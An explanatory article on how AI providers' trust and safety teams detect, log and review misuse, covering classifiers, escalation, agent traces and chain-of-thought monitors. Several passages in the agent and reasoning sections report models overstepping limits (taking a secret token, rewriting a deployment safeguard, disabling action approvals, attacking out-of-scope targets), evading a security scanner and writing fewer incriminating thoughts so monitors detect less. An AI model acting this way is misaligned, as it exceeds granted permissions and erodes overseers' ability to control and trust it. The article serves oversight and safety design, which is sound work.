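# What trust and safety teams see of deployed AI models, and how it guides moderation and escalation

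## What does a trust and safety team at an AI company need to see?

A trust and safety team writes and enforces a service's rules of use and responds to misuse and to danger to people. Social networks, marketplaces and dating sites had such teams long before chatbots existed, but practitioners still disagree about what the field covers. *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023), a report by the think tank Atlantic Council, found no definition that holds for every audience. Some experts use the term for the teams that protect users from harmful and unwanted experiences, and others for the study of how people abuse the internet to hurt one another, often by using products as they were designed to be used.

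AI companies now employ trust and safety teams too. A provider is the company that runs a model, such as OpenAI for the models behind ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude. A deployer is a business that builds its own product or internal tool on a provider's model. For example, an airline would be a deployer if its support chatbot ran on a provider's model, and its passengers might never learn whose model it used.

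Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes its Safeguards team as a mix of people from policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. They need different views of the same traffic. An enforcement specialist wants to know whether one person broke a rule, while an engineer wants to know how often a safety check misfires. People who have never used the product may also depend on what the team sees. This became clear in 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting police to alarming chat logs related to the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

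### From a message to an outcome

In a hypothetical case, someone asks a consumer chatbot which door of the county courthouse stays unlocked in the evening. A courier, a novelist, or a person with a grudge against a judge might ask that.

The provider's software examines the message while the model is processing it. Classifiers do much of this work. These automated systems score text, images or actions for signs of a given harm. Anthropic builds its classifiers from versions of Claude, each prompted or specially trained to detect one type of violation, and can run several at once during a conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists other tools besides classifiers: reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abusive images.

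A high score can change the answer itself. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives along with the user's message. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the model from responding at all. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sends sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a different model from the one the user had been talking to. Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, an essay by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, says that most teams show the response while the output check is still running because they expect most responses to be fine. The user may therefore read a harmful answer before the check flags it.

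The system flags a few messages and takes no further action on the rest. A flag marks an interaction or account that may need attention, and a person can place one too. It may lead to human review, in which an authorised person reads the flagged content and decides what to do. Staff could not read everything, because Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

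OpenAI says that its reviewers look at the content, the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time, because automated systems can detect a worrying signal but miss the intent behind it. The reviewer may dismiss the case or give it low priority. If the reviewer finds a violation, OpenAI can disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to block new ones, and the user can appeal. A harder case goes to people inside the company with more expertise or authority, which is called escalation. Reporting a case to someone outside the company, such as the police, is called a referral. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. By its own count, it made more than 200 such referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that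 OpenAI gave no baseline, so it is unclear from the figure whether referrals are rising.

Some enforcement happens before a person reviews the case. When ChatGPT identifies a request for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), it stops the conversation, shows a warning and hides the chat from the user's history, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT can suspend accounts over CSAM requests*. OpenAI may also suspend the account temporarily, but closes it permanently only after a separate review. In late October 2026, the company announced a similar measure for violence. According to CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention*, ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. An automatic pause does limited damage if the software wrongly flags a crime writer,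 but a permanent ban or a call to the police is much harder to undo, which is a good reason to have a person review the case first.

That person doesn't have to work for the company that built the chatbot. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes an AI coaching tool that clients use between therapy sessions. A second language model checks each conversation in parallel for distress, references to self-harm or signs of an unsafe situation. If it finds a serious concern, the system pauses the chat, displays crisis resources and notifies the client's therapist, who can read the conversation and switch the tool off. The therapist already knows the client, while a reviewer at a large provider generally has only the record.

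The record holds content and metadata, meaning data about an interaction other than its content, such as the time, account, model version and classifier score. The retention period is how long the company keeps a record before deleting it. This limits everything described above, because nobody can review a deleted conversation. Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing them.

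### How this differs from moderating social media

Many of the methods come from social media, where the basic decision was whether to leave a post up or take it down. Moderators there learned to rely on behaviour more than words, because people could evade filters by misspelling a slur or putting text inside an image. Forum AI gives the example of a misinformation classifier that might make little use of what a post said and instead measure the speed and pattern of resharing. A chatbot conversation usually involves only one person, and nobody reshares it. Providers do use behavioural signals from accounts and from the service as a whole, as the essay acknowledges, but they have to rely far more on the content, which is the most private part.

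Other users don't see a person's conversation with a chatbot. On many platforms, any user who comes across something unsuitable can file what moderators call a bystander report, as described in *Policy Development*, guidance from TSPA, the professional association for trust and safety workers. Private messages are the closest equivalent to a chatbot on those platforms, and users expect the company to scrutinise them less heavily. But even a private message has a recipient who can complain about it. When someone plans a crime with a chatbot, no other person is in the conversation to report it.

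Users can, in principle, report bad answers. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025) found that the policies of generative AI tools covered the major moderation practices but lacked detail on how to report problematic output or appeal a decision. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes a more organised channel. People who believe an AI system has harmed them would submit reports, and an evaluator would pool the reports over time, since one bad experience does not show a fault in the system. This would help a team find a model that gives poor medical advice, but would do little to identify users who got harmful help and are satisfied with it.

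Outsiders sometimes notice the results of misuse, usually after the material has left the chat and appeared elsewhere. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on the group that investigates serious misuse, lists intelligence partners and open sources among the group's sources of leads, along with the company's own detection tools and enforcement staff.

The larger change is that a chatbot writes half of the conversation, whereas a social network hosts what its users say, and the chatbot's provider has to answer for the wording. *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation* (2024) notes that AI companies have faced allegations of political bias over the text and images their models produce, much as social media companies did over how they ranked posts. Harm can also appear in either the user's messages or the model's replies, and a team that reviews only one will miss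 some of it.

In the courthouse example, the harm, if there is any, lies in the user's intent. The answer might be public information that the clerk would give to anyone. When a user in crisis receives a cold or dangerous reply, the harm lies in the model's answer. That user has broken no rule, and banning the account would make matters worse. The remedy is to change the model. Anthropic says that when its detection systems find harmful outputs, the Safeguards team can work with Claude's training staff to change the training process or the system prompt.

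AI models can also cause harm through their actions. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, such as by running code or operating a computer's mouse and keyboard. Before Anthropic released its computer use tool, its tests showed that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam, so the company built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for accounts with signs of misuse. It also added protections against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. The user's request may be innocent even when the agent follows an attacker's instructions, so a trust and safety team also needs a record of what the agent read and did.

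Forum AI concludes that when there is no post to take down, the useful question is what the model should say. It argues that most of the investment should therefore go into training, and that if output filters have to catch a lot, something has gone wrong earlier in the process. That seems right for bad answers but less convincing for misuse, because even good training can't identify who is asking about the courthouse door, and some schemes consist entirely of requests that a well-behaved model should fulfil.

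Parts of the older practice carry over. Tech Coalition's *Transparency reporting for generative AI*, guidance from an industry group that works against online child sexual exploitation, keeps the platforms' basic counts of abusive content found and acted on, accounts acted on, and reports to outside authorities. It suggests that model developers also count rejected prompts and closed conversations, which have no obvious counterpart in a system built around taking down posts.

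### One interaction, one account, the whole service

What a team needs to see depends on the decision. A single interaction is enough for some decisions, such as whether to answer, whether to steer or stop the reply, and whether the request breaks a rule. Software makes most of these decisions in real time. Some violations are plain from one exchange, as when a user uploads an image that matches a known abusive one. But a team can't tell from the courthouse question alone what the user wants.

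The account's history might clarify what a message means. OpenAI notes that a message can look harmless alone while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something more worrying. If the same user has spent three weeks writing about the judge who ruled against him in a custody case, a reviewer would probably escalate the question about the door. If he spent those weeks drafting chapters of a thriller, the reviewer can dismiss the flag. History can clear people as well as incriminate them, which is easy to forget in discussions of surveillance. Decisions to warn, suspend, ban, escalate or refer a user belong at the account level.

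Some decisions depend on patterns across the whole service. In late September 2024, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts using similarly structured prompts to generate spam meant to raise websites' search rankings. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that no single conversation broke the company's rules, but the coordinated behaviour did, and Anthropic removed the network. The Clio tool, which Anthropic renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026, sorts conversations into topic groups so that analysts first see a description of each group, not the conversations themselves. Staff with a trust and safety reason can then trace a suspicious group to the individual accounts behind it.

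Teams also need to look across accounts to detect influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, since banned, that promoted a supposed expert community based in Israel. A reviewer who read only one of those chats might have seen little more than someone drafting a post.

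The service-wide view also shows a team where its own safeguards fail. Anthropic used Clio to look for unforeseen harms when it launched computer use and again before the 2024 US election. Someone has to think of a harm before building a classifier for it, but grouping conversations by topic can reveal activity that nobody thought to look for.

### What more visibility costs

Each wider view lets reviewers catch some harm that they would miss with a narrower one, but it also gives them more to read and exposes more private conversations, most of them innocent. This trade-off is central to the work, and it is easy to find cases where the view was too wide or too narrow.

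Anthropic compared its classifiers' flags with Clio's and found that the classifiers sometimes missed violating content when the user had asked for a translation. According to CNA, the non-profit Common Sense Media found in October 2026 that ChatGPT's teen version often alerted parents late or not at all to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Yet the comparison with Clio also turned up flags on job seekers asking for help with their own CVs, programmers asking ordinary questions about network security, and players discussing combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. The two systems' ratings of concern for groups of conversations had a correlation of 0.71, though two automated systems can agree and both be wrong.

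A false alarm that reaches human review wastes a reviewer's time and lets a stranger read something private for no good reason. The reviewer may also see much more than the flagged message because, as TSPA observes, companies' systems link content to the account that shared it, the account's history, personal details and other metadata. TSPA therefore advises teams to decide, before they handle any data, what they need it for, who should have access and how long to keep it.

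Better tools can ease the trade-off. In November 2026 OpenAI released a new classifier for abusive images, announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse with new tools*. According to Kumari, in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*, the company's early internal tests suggested that the classifier could cut the number of images needing review by 48 per cent while finding roughly as many abusive ones. OpenAI also said that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse as before. This follows from the first result, because if reviewers receive 52 per cent as many images and the number of abusive ones stays the same, each image is 1.9 times as likely to be abusive. Reviewers therefore open fewer images that they had no reason to see.

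Classifiers that look for violent intent in text probably won't work as well as those that detect abusive images. An abusive image usually contains the evidence of abuse, but the question about the courthouse door doesn't show why the person asked it. A reviewer has to read more of what that person wrote to judge them fairly.

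## What has to be recorded about each interaction?

A reviewer usually opens a flagged case after the conversation has ended and has to reconstruct it from whatever the provider kept. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, its abuse monitoring logs may contain prompts and responses, along with metadata derived from them, such as classifier outputs. OpenAI creates these logs by default when businesses use its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model.

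A useful record would hold at least these fields:

| Field | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Conversation and request identifiers | Which messages belong together, and which one set off the flag |
| Account and end-user identifier | Whether the same person sent other messages |
| Time | What came first, and how quickly one message followed another |
| Model version | Which model wrote the answer |
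| System prompt | What standing instructions the model had |
| Prompt | What the user asked for |
| Response | What the user got |
| Attached files | What "this" or "it" in the prompt refers to |
| Memory | What the model had to go on from earlier chats |
| Classifier scores | Why the system raised the flag |
| Refusals and model switches | Whether a safeguard changed the answer |
| Earlier enforcement | Whether the provider had already warned or restricted this user |

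### Finding the exchange and the person

Reviewers can't open any record without an identifier. At Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models, among others, through its Azure cloud service, authorised employees retrieve flagged prompts and responses by request identifier after a team manager approves their access. Each request also carries an identifier for the customer's Azure resource, which Microsoft uses to keep customers' data apart.

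The account identifier links conversations from the same account. When a business sends requests on behalf of its customers, the provider may see only the business's account, so OpenAI recommends adding a pseudonymous identifier for each end user, such as a scrambled email address.

Times help a reviewer to interpret repetition. Forty similar questions within a minute suggest a script, while forty over a year suggest a hobby.

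### What the model was working from

A product name can cover several versions of a model. OpenAI offers developers dated snapshots, such as GPT-5.4 from 5 March 2026, as well as names without dates. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its most capable widely available model, OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may differ from those published at launch because it may have tested later versions. A log entry with only the product name may therefore not show which version the user was talking to.

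The system prompt can matter as much as the model. For the same report, OpenAI tested models in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused unintended outcomes, such as disclosing data or making unauthorised purchases, at a rate of 18.8 per cent. When OpenAI added a policy telling the model when to stop and ask the user, the rate fell to 8.0 per cent. OpenAI made these tests deliberately hard, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but the drop is a reason to record the system prompt. A reviewer who reads only the conversation can't tell whether the model ignored an instruction to ask first or never received one.

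Attached files can supply most of a message's meaning. A reviewer can't interpret "Is this enough?" without seeing the photograph that came with it. Memory, the information a chatbot carries over from earlier conversations, causes a similar problem when an answer draws on something that isn't in the chat. OpenAI also has a safeguard called safety context, which combines safety signals from a user's different conversations. If it influenced an answer, the reviewer needs to know what it contained when the answer was generated.

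### What the safeguards did

A reviewer can tell from a classifier score why a case is in the queue if they know what the classifier was scoring. Microsoft uses one set of classifiers to sort prompts and responses into categories of harm and rate the severity of each. It separately scores a customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional, as when someone repeatedly tries to break the model's safeguards. A mild message can come from a customer with a high pattern score, so a reviewer who confused the two scores would misjudge the message.

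The log needs a separate field for refusals because an empty response is ambiguous. OpenAI may hold back a reply to a suspicious user while it runs extra checks, and if the reply fails them, the user sees nothing. Without an explanation in the log, this would look the same as a dropped connection. The difference matters when someone has to judge how much dangerous help a user received. The log also has to record the model version for each reply, because ChatGPT can switch to a different model for sensitive parts of a conversation.

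The log should show any earlier enforcement against the user, because it can change the model's answer as well as the reviewer's opinion of the user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, says the company trained Astra to refuse a broader range of risky requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people could get different answers to the same question, and a reviewer who couldn't see the flag might report a fault in the model. The log should also show whether misuse continued after a warning. With GPT-5, OpenAI emails a business whose traffic repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds, and ends its access to the model if the requests continue, usually after seven days.

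### One sentence about a rifle

For example, a classifier might flag the sentence "I need the rifle working by Friday." A hunter, a farmer or a film armourer could have written it, but so could someone planning to shoot a former colleague. The sentence alone doesn't justify a ban, but a reviewer can't confidently dismiss the flag either, so they should read the conversation.

The conversation is mundane. The user describes a bolt that sticks and asks which oil to use. He also asks whether a gunsmith could fix it in two days, because he is going deer hunting with his brother at the weekend. The model suggests a few causes and recommends the gunsmith. A reviewer who read only the conversation would reasonably dismiss the flag.

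Then the reviewer opens the account's history. For three weeks the man has been writing about his ex-wife. Twice he asked the model to help him find her new address, and the model refused. Ten days ago the provider warned him about a message that threatened her. He has never mentioned hunting or a brother before. The reviewer should now escalate. The hunting trip may still be real, and someone with more expertise should weigh that possibility.

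The dismissal would have stood if the man had spent two years asking about deer, permits and venison recipes, because that history would have let the reviewer close the case with much more confidence than the conversation alone allowed.

The case for escalating depended on the refusals, the warning and the account identifier that tied them to the flagged sentence. If the provider had already deleted those records, the reviewer would have dismissed the flag. To decide correctly, the reviewer also had to read three weeks of a stranger's messages about the end of a marriage.

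### What agents add

For an agent, the record also has to include a trace, which lists the agent's steps in order, with its tool calls and their results. Reviewers need the trace to tell whether the user asked for what the agent did. If an agent deletes files from a company's cloud storage, banning the employee who was using it makes sense if they ordered the deletion out of spite, but not if they gave a careless instruction or asked for something else entirely.

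OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which the company told a model built for long tasks to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model was working on a public project whose instructions told contributors to submit results on the code-sharing site GitHub. It followed the project's instructions and circumvented restrictions on outside access to do so. A reviewer who saw only those instructions and the submission would conclude that the model had done as it was told. The reviewer would also need the user's instruction to see that it had not.

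Other cases are less clear-cut. The Astra system card gives examples from a simulation in which OpenAI had the model continue earlier internal coding tasks. In one, the user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Nothing in the conversation explicitly allowed it to take the token. In another, the user asked for emergency changes to go live directly from unreviewed code. A safeguard blocked this, so Astra changed the deployment script to make an exception. The user had asked for something the safeguard existed to prevent, but had not asked Astra to rewrite the safeguard. To apportion responsibility, a reviewer would need the exact request, the block and the change to the script.

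Permissions belong in the trace for a similar reason. Another user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper that would fix failing code checks. Astra let the helper take every available action in its connected chat, code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions. If the helper later did damage, a trace of the damage alone would not show when the helper got the permissions that made it possible.

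The result of a tool call can also reverse a reviewer's first impression of it. OpenAI's July post mentions a model that tried to clear some stuck processes with a command to kill every process it had permission to kill. The command timed out and never ran. A reviewer who saw the call without its result would record a serious disruption that didn't happen.

The trace should record the time of every instruction and action, because they can overlap. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, the model can keep working while a tool runs, and the tool's result returns later under the original call's identifier. Users can also send new instructions while the model is working. Suppose an agent deletes a folder at 10.02 and the user writes "fine, clear out the old files" at 10.03. If the trace listed instructions and actions separately, without times, the user would appear to have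 approved the deletion in advance. Astra can also delegate parts of a task to other agents, so each step needs a label showing which agent took it and who instructed that agent.

### Monitoring a whole sequence of actions

Many safety controls check one action at a time. OpenAI argued in a July post that this is not enough for a model that works for hours or days, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence produces something the user would never have approved. After several incidents, the company paused internal use of its long-running model and built a monitor that reviews the entire sequence of actions as it develops.

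The monitor looks for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a constraint set by the user. When it finds them, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the work and can let the session continue if the alarm was false. The users were people working with the model inside OpenAI. The post doesn't mention alerts to a trust and safety team.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. The post gives no detection or false alarm rate, but OpenAI says that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has been tuning the system to interrupt people less. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is limited and comes from the company that built the system.

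When OpenAI released Astra in September, it extended similar monitoring to all external use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, says that the system checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The system can stop a conversation automatically only if the software sending the requests preserves context in certain ways that allow a later request to be recognised as a continuation. Otherwise, the system can still send an alert. The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each step in advance, so an action may be complete before the alert, and stopping the agent doesn't undo it.

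The alert goes mainly to the customer. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users to open the findings and compare the agent's actions with what they intended. Businesses can also route alerts to a system their own staff operate. Alerting the customer makes sense when an agent may have misunderstood, because the user knows best what the instruction meant. It helps little when the user intended the harm, so a provider still needs misuse classifiers and reviewers for those cases. An account's history should also distinguish misalignment flags from misuse flags. OpenAI says that a misalignment flag doesn't establish that the user broke a rule, or even that the agent disobeyed.

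### What a model's written reasoning can show

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. It can show a motive that the actions leave unclear. In one of the incidents behind OpenAI's July post, the model wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was taking steps to get around a security scanner. That makes an innocent mistake a much less likely explanation.

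OpenAI compared monitors that read only Astra's reasoning, only its actions, or both. It concluded that actions alone would be enough to expose many severe problems, such as highly destructive behaviour. They were less informative about subtle misconduct. If a model does poor work on a safety research task, its actions may not show whether it underperformed on purpose or lacked the ability. The monitor OpenAI uses for Astra's customers reads both reasoning and actions.

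The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a case where reviewers needed a record of both the model's actions and its reasoning. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. In a subset of runs likely to provoke out-of-scope behaviour, Astra always considered in its reasoning what it had permission to attack, but often attacked other targets anyway. It frequently tried to ask the user for permission and sometimes proceeded after receiving only automated messages. In some of those runs, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. From the actions alone, a reviewer might have thought that Astra mistook an automatic reply for consent.

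A model's reasoning is much weaker evidence about the user. If the model writes that the person asking about a rifle is probably a hunter, that is a guess based on messages the reviewer can also read. The reasoning may also leave out things that influenced the model. Gizmodo reports that Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring agents through their reasoning valuable but "fragile".

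In September 2026 OpenAI reported that misbehaviour was harder for monitoring systems to detect in Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it wrote there. It could also do more without writing out any reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. However, the evidence that Astra could evade monitors came largely from tests that instructed it to do so, and OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text. Overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

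When a model's reasoning describes breaking a rule, a reviewer can still treat it as strong evidence that the model knew what it was doing. But reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence of innocence than it used to be, because a model that writes down fewer incriminating thoughts will look innocent more often.

The same problem affects OpenAI's own figures. In the simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. OpenAI says it identified misbehaviour by judging the models' chains of thought, so part of the fall could be misbehaviour that Astra didn't reveal in its chain of thought. That probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because Astra also did better in the simulated offices, where OpenAI measured outcomes. Without the confirmation policy, its rate of unauthorised transactions there was 6.8 per cent, against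 38.0 per cent for its predecessor.

Some outside experts worry more about future models. According to Fortune (2026), they feared that Astra's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, would encourage other companies to take the technique further, until no human could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting non-profit AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but that it would soon have much less confidence in its current monitors if later models decline in the same way. It is investigating alternatives that examine a model's internal activity directly.

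### Gaps, edits and reruns

A good record shows whether an empty field means that nothing happened or that nobody kept the data. Under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps customer content for abuse monitoring only when its scan flags an image or file as possible CSAM, and its misalignment alerts can come without a reason. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate for customers who have opted out of human review. Even for ordinary customers, OpenAI's documentation lists no abuse-monitoring retention for audio transcription. When a reviewer finds no earlier warnings on an account, the record should show how far back the search went and which services it covered.

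Records of what agents do have further gaps. When an agent uses a tool run by another company, that company's policy determines how long the tool's data is kept. OpenAI's hosted agents run code on temporary computers, whose contents are lost when the computers expire or someone deletes them. A trace may therefore show that an agent created a file that no one can open anymore.

The log should also preserve material that is later deleted or replaced. OpenAI distinguishes the abuse monitoring log from application state, the data that a feature needs to work, such as a saved conversation or an uploaded file. Customers can delete files themselves, and if the log held only a link to a deleted file, the reviewer would see a question about a document but not the document. Long conversations can also go through compaction, in which software replaces earlier material with a shorter version so that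 the model can continue. The log should therefore include both the original messages and what the model received. Otherwise, a reviewer might blame the model for ignoring an instruction that compaction had removed.

Teams should record corrections beside the original entry. Microsoft's reviewers can confirm or correct a classifier's decision, and if a correction overwrote the old score, nobody could later work out why the case had gone to human review. OpenAI set a decent example in the Astra system card when, after finding that it had misconfigured a set of health tests, it revised the results and added a dated note explaining why.

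Running an old prompt again is a poor way to fill a gap in the record, even when the same model is still available. OpenAI cautions that its replayed tasks may not reproduce the same misbehaviour, because the model's output varies by chance and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. For the Astra simulation, another model had to invent the tools' responses. A judge model that compared each original run with its simulated counterpart picked the simulated one as real 42.6 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 per cent of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.

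Once the provider has replaced the model, rerunning the prompt shows only how the new model would respond. That may help engineers check whether they have fixed a dangerous answer, but it can't establish what the user read. A decision about the user therefore has to be based on the response saved at the time.

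## How is it decided which interactions a person reviews?

Software picks most of the cases that people review, so whether a stranger reads someone's conversation depends on how accurate that software is and how many false alarms the provider will accept.

### What the detection tools do

Two of the tools that OpenAI lists, hash matching and blocklists, compare new material with known material. Hash matching computes a short string of characters, called a hash, from an image and compares it with the hashes of known abusive images. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone crops the picture or saves it at a lower quality, so child-safety systems generally use perceptual hashes, which stay similar as long as the picture looks similar. A match is strong evidence, and nobody has to look at the image to get it. But the method can't find an image that nobody has catalogued, including a new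 one made by an image generator.

A blocklist contains words, phrases or web addresses that software searches for. OpenAI gets some of its blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material. The search is almost instant, and staff can easily see why a message matched. But the search misses misspelled words, as it did on social media, and it also flags messages from researchers and survivors of abuse who use listed words innocently.

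Classifiers can score material that isn't on any list. Traditionally, people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and training adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is trained without the written policy that the labellers followed. It learns the rule only from the examples, so a team that changes the rule has to retrain it.

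A reasoning model can work from the policy itself. In October 2025 OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, for anyone to download. The team supplies a policy and some content, and the model returns a classification and its reasoning. In the courthouse example, a team could write that a question about access to a public building needs review only if the user has also expressed hostility towards someone who works there. If that rule flagged too many couriers, the team could rewrite it the same day.

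Gpt-oss-safeguard is flexible, but OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it, and it is too slow and expensive to run on everything. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models had to apply several policies at once. The larger model matched the reference labels on every policy for 46.3 per cent of the test items, compared with 52.2 per cent for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool. The score makes the model seem less accurate than it is, because an item counted as a failure if even one of its labels was wrong.

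Before relying on the model's reasoning, a reviewer should also compare it with the policy the model was supposed to apply, even if the explanation reads fluently. OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect that policy.

### Blocking an answer or queuing it for review

Checks that can stop an answer have to finish quickly because the user is waiting. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says ChatGPT automatically blocks responses when classifiers find they go against the model's safety training. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner evaluates the output in steps and blocks unsafe material in real time. If one of these checks blocks an answer by mistake, the user gets an unnecessary refusal, but nobody has to read the conversation.

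Other checks run after the answer, or alongside it without delaying it. They can use a slower model and consider more of the conversation. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner this way so that users don't have to wait, and can still intervene if Safety Reasoner finds something unsafe. When OpenAI detects users who are planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to specialised pipelines where a small team reviews them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a similar division for cyberattacks, in which the company trains the model to refuse, runs classifiers around it, and also looks for abuse offline.

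A team can use the same classifier to block answers and to select conversations for human review, with a different threshold score for each. For example, it might block any answer that scores above 0.95 and queue any conversation that scores above 0.6. Lowering a threshold catches more real cases but also flags more innocent people.

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that some content that should have been blocked had got through, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity. The company said it was tuning the thresholds. This works when the missed content scored just below the threshold. If the content scored very low, a threshold low enough to catch it would also catch a lot of harmless conversation, and training a better classifier would make more sense.

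### Screening everything cheaply first

Checking every message with a model as capable as the one being monitored could double a provider's computing costs. Providers therefore use staged detection, in which a first check that needs little computing power screens every message and a second, more demanding check re-examines only the messages the first one flags. The first check can raise many false alarms as long as it misses very little, because the second can dismiss them before a user is refused an answer or a person reads the conversation.

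OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find content about biology and self-harm, and then Safety Reasoner to classify it in detail. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16 per cent of total computing in some launches. OpenAI often starts a launch with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks in practice.

Anthropic's work shows that screening conversations can take much less compute. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run the model. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced this design with one that starts with a probe.

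A probe is a small classifier that works on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Because the model already computes these numbers, running the probe takes almost no extra computation. Anthropic's probe scores the exchange continuously as the model writes. Anthropic smoothed the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word wouldn't stop an answer. When the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

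Anthropic tried this on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier, and the full system marked 0.05 per cent of queries for refusal. The system used roughly a fortieth of the computing needed to run a single, larger classifier on all traffic.

The probe contributed less to the fall in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent than it might seem. Anthropic's updated version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent of production queries, and a staged system without a probe refused 0.036 per cent, less than the final system. The probe's clearest benefit was to cut cost by a factor of about eight. People trying to defeat the final system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the version without a probe. That is a lower rate, but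 with so few weaknesses found, the difference could easily be due to chance.

These classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many of the flagged queries were real attempts, so the false-positive rate (the share of harmless queries that the system flags) is known only to be at most about 0.05 per cent.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested ways to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. False alarms are harder to avoid here because these requests can look very much like those from people who defend computers for a living. The researchers' combined system treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as an attack if it is above an upper one. It sends the request to a larger model only if the score falls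 in between.

The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone when it sent about 8 per cent of requests to Gemini, though the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a combined system can beat Gemini alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Their results for the separate parts varied greatly with the kind of request:

| Test | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
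|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on very long, harmless coding requests | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on short, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms on longer, harmless conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Missed short requests for attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attack requests inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
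| Missed conversations that turned malicious gradually | 26.3% | 13.5% |

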